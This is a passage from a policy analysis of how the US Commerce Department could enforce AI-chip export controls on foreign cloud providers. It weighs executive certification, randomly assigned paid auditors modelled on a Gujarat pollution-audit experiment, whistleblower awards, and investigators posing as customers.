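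Prison is a stronger threat, but prosecutors have to prove that a particular person acted wilfully, and senior managers are often not involved in the details. After an investigation into $2.5 billion of chip smuggling to China, the server maker Supermicro dismissed several employees and said that senior management had not known, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. That may well be true, but punishing only people who knew gives managers a reason not to ask.

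BIS could instead require a named executive to certify that the provider has traced the owners of every tenant above a set size. Knowingly making a false statement to the US government is a crime, so the executive would have good reason to check the evidence before signing. Some executives would refuse any customer with a complicated ownership structure, including innocent ones, much as banks drop customers that are expensive to check. The requirement would also be weaker abroad, because American prosecutors may struggle to reach a data-center manager in Johor. BIS can deny that manager's export privileges, but this has little effect on someone who has already collected five years of bonuses and left the industry.

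## Independent auditors, whistleblowers and test customers

To deter a typical cloud provider, BIS may need to about double its chance of punishing a hidden Chinese tenancy. Besides hiring more inspectors, it could get information from people the provider does not control. Outside auditors can examine customer files, employees can report what they see at work, and investigators can pose as customers to see what the provider asks them.

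### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test a way to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements and making up the results.

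The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
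- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The first two rows of the table cover particles in smoke. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of it.

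| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that re-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The new system greatly reduced cheating but did not end it, since assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants, so the new system did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

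Average pollution at plants with assigned auditors also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator acted mainly against the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. As with bank inspections in Italy, companies responded when they expected the authorities to act.

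The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not assigned at random.

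The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the researchers call these estimates tentative. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed fee.

### Auditing a provider's customers

The independent laboratories that test chips under the January 2026 rule may gain nothing from the export except their testing fee, and BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. But the exporter chooses the laboratory and can choose another for the next shipment. In Gujarat, auditors' fees gave them a reason to lie, because the plants that paid them could hire someone more lenient.

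This weakness may not matter much for chips, because BIS could expose a dishonest laboratory by measuring the performance of another chip from the same batch. It matters more for customer checks, where a careless auditor can say that the documents looked genuine.

A similar rule for customer checks would therefore have to do more than ban financial stakes. BIS would assign the auditor and pay it a fixed fee from a pool that providers fund according to their computing power. A second auditor would repeat some of the checks. Auditors would also need a legal right to see contracts, payment records and the allocation of chips to tenants.

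The auditor could start by counting the chips in the building and matching their hours of use to named tenants. If a data center has 5,000 chips in use but its tenants account for only 4,200, somebody is using the other 800. The auditor would then find out who owns the largest tenants and who pays their bills. This is easier in one respect than auditing a factory, because a provider's billing records cover the whole year. Gujarat's plants knew the auditor's dates in advance and could run cleaner for a day.

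If 200 foreign data centers each needed a $100,000 annual audit, and a second auditor repeated one in five at the same price, the total would be $24 million a year, or $120,000 per data center. That total is about a fifth of the budget of BIS's enforcement arm. A provider renting out 800 chips at the price in Oracle's deal with Tencent would earn $11.2 million a year and pay about 1 percent of it for audits.

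The main weakness is that a re-check cannot expose an error both auditors make. A college that measured the same chimney learned how much it was really polluting, but two auditors who see the same forged certificate of ownership may both approve the tenant. The second auditor could use different sources, such as court records or a visit to the tenant's office, but this would cost more. Duflo and colleagues warn of another danger, that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

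Providers might also try to stay outside the scheme. In Gujarat about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. A cloud company could divide a data center among several subsidiaries and make the same argument. BIS could respond by making chip deliveries depend on a completed audit.

Providers can reasonably object that an auditor would learn their prices and customer lists, which competitors would want. But financial auditors already see such information under a duty of confidentiality, and export-control auditors would not need customers' code or data. They could send BIS only the names of tenants they could not clear. American providers would also need their customers' consent to satisfy the Stored Communications Act.

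### Paying informants

An employee may know things an auditor wouldn't find in a file, such as a manager's instruction not to ask about a customer's parent company. Reporting an employer is risky, though, so several US agencies pay informants a share of any resulting penalties.

FinCEN runs one of these programs. In 2021 Congress allowed it to pay people who report money laundering up to 30 percent of the penalties collected, but set no minimum and made payment depend on future appropriations. According to FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), Congress set a minimum of 10 percent in December 2022, created a fund for awards that is financed by penalties, and extended the program to sanctions violations. Awards are available only in cases that produce penalties above $1 million. Informants do not need first-hand knowledge, and can qualify by reporting to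 their employer, even if reporting is part of their job.

FinCEN opened a website for tips in February 2026 and would pay awards from a $300 million fund, according to *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods. In September it asked for tips on Iran-related finance and said they could earn awards, Newsroom America reported.

The program does not cover the law behind the chip controls. An engineer who reported that a neocloud was serving a sanctioned Iranian company could qualify for an award, but one who reported an unlicensed Chinese tenant generally could not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the proposed rule would let FinCEN pass tips to BIS. That would help investigators, but the second engineer would still generally not qualify for an award.

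The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program at BIS. Under the Senate text that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, informants would share 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected. Foreigners would be eligible, which matters because many of the data centers are in Southeast Asia. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to investigate if it was. An employee whose company retaliated could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

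The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The Senate bill was still pending in the House on June 11 (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress gives it final approval before then.

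Under the House bill, informants can receive an award only if the fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, while the Senate text sets no minimum. The maximum fine is usually twice the value of the transaction, so an informant who reported a single illegal rental worth less than $500,000 would receive nothing under the House version.

Suppose a salesperson would earn a $200,000 commission on a $20 million contract but discovers that the customer is a front. The maximum fine is $40 million, so the whistleblower award could be between $4 million and $12 million. Even with a one-in-twenty chance that the tip leads to such a fine, the expected award is $200,000 to $600,000, at least as much as the commission.

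Tips could also strengthen deterrence considerably. If five employees know about a hidden tenant and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it during the lease, BIS has a 14 percent chance of hearing from at least one. If 70 percent of such tips lead to a penalty, the provider's chance of punishment rises from 8 to about 17 percent, just above the level needed to deter it at a 30 percent margin. These figures are guesses, but tips should lead to penalties more often than inspections do, because an insider can help prove what the provider knew.

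### Do awards uncover violations?

The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that favours the bill, credits the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower award program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over about a decade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, awarded ten people more than $150 million between July and September 2026, according to Newsroom America. Another 14 people shared an award that November, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

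These totals do not show how many cases the agencies would have found anyway, or how many informants would have come forward without payment. A comparison between industries is more useful. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. But health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

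Awards cost taxpayers little because violators fund them, but BIS has to read the tips. If 2,000 arrived each year and each took a day to assess, BIS would need about nine more full-time staff. The Senate text discourages weak reports by requiring anyone who wants an award to submit information under penalty of perjury. BIS could also bar people who repeatedly sent non-credible reports.

A provider could defeat the whistleblower program by confining knowledge of violations to people who cannot easily claim an award. The Senate text generally excludes those who learned of a violation through compliance or internal-audit work, unless they reported it inside the company at least 120 days earlier or another exception applies. This gives companies time to correct mistakes, but a well-run provider sends every suspicion to one compliance office, so the employees who know most may have to wait four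 months to qualify for an award. By then the provider could have quietly ended the customer's contract. FinCEN's program is better designed here because employees can qualify for an award by reporting a problem as part of their job.

Awards also fail if BIS cannot collect a fine. An engineer at an indebted neocloud in Johor might risk a career for 30 percent of a fine the company never pays, and an American court would struggle to get that engineer reinstated. BIS could pay a modest fixed sum for tips that lead to a denial order or an Entity List addition, but Congress would have to authorise it.

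Companies worry that awards will encourage employees to copy confidential files. The Senate text protects only lawful acts and bars awards for information an employee obtained by committing a crime. It does not mention the Stored Communications Act, so an employee of an American provider might be reluctant to hand over customer records. The employee could instead tell BIS which customer to ask about, and BIS could demand the records itself.

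### Posing as a customer

Auditors and whistleblowers can reveal how a provider handled its real customers, but BIS may never learn who those customers were, and so whether the provider handled them correctly. When investigators invent a test customer, they know from the start how the provider should respond.

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, first used this method on the firms that set up companies for clients. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), they describe sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company without revealing who owned it. They made some of these invented clients seem harmless and gave others signs of corruption or terrorist financing.

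International standards required the firms to identify their clients. But in 48 percent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules and the penalties for breaking them did not make firms more careful, but offering extra money made them less careful. A Chinese company that wanted to rent chips through a front company could use the same kind of firm, and would probably have little trouble finding one that did not ask for identity documents.

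The researchers then tested banks, approaching them through a dozen real companies they had incorporated around the world (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks responded little to either the risk a customer posed or the reward it offered. It suggests that banks may follow habits and standard procedures, called "organizational scripts", without weighing each customer.

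If cloud providers behave the same way, larger fines may change their sign-up procedures less than a cost-benefit calculation would predict. BIS might achieve more by telling providers exactly which ownership documents to demand, because employees would then have better instructions to follow. This would help less with an anchor tenant, because senior managers probably decide on each such contract individually and know what it is worth.

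### Testing cloud sign-up and resellers

BIS could run a similar test by registering companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia and asking providers for 800 H100s, just over the licensing threshold. Some companies would have simple local ownership. Others would appear to have a Chinese parent. Providers could find some of these parents in the first document, but would have to trace three layers of ownership to find the rest. A few companies would offer to pay extra for a quick decision or refuse to name a parent. The investigators would record what each provider asked for, whether it verified the answers, and whether it offered a contract, then withdraw before signing.

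Without the companies that have simple ownership, a provider that refused every unfamiliar customer would get a perfect score. Including them would also show how often the controls harm innocent businesses.

BIS could test local resellers by having half of the companies apply through them and comparing the results. If providers detected 60 percent of the apparent fronts that applied directly but only 10 percent of those that came through resellers, BIS would know where to tighten the rules. With the provider's cooperation, it could also check how much of the customer's information the reseller passed on.

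Sending one test customer to each of 200 data centers would measure the industry's overall detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. Judging a single provider is harder, because a careful provider that detects 90 percent of front companies would still have a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of five test customers. BIS should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to inspect a provider, not as proof of carelessness.

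A provider that failed a test would probably not have committed a violation, because the invented customer has no real Chinese parent. BIS could still use the results, for example by making the exemption for American companies depend on them. At $2,500 each, 400 tests would cost $1 million, less than 1 percent of the enforcement arm's budget.

Providers could defeat the tests by learning to recognise them. A newly registered company with no website or employees looks suspicious for reasons unrelated to China, and providers might warn one another about it. BIS would have to replace its test companies regularly and give them believable histories. It could not easily pose as an anchor tenant, which might negotiate for months and send engineers to inspect the building. Testing therefore suits ordinary sign-ups and resellers best.

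Test customers raise fewer privacy concerns than audits or tips, because the investigators see only what a provider tells applicants. They would learn some prices, which BIS could keep confidential. Providers might object more strongly to the deception and the wasted staff time. Findley and colleagues argue that the ethics of such experiments should depend on the public good, and that studying rich and powerful organisations helps hold them to account. Their argument is convincing when a large provider has to answer a few emails, but less so when a small neocloud spends weeks preparing a bid. Foreign governments may also object to American officials working under false names on their territory, so BIS would need their consent or a local partner such as Singapore's customs service.
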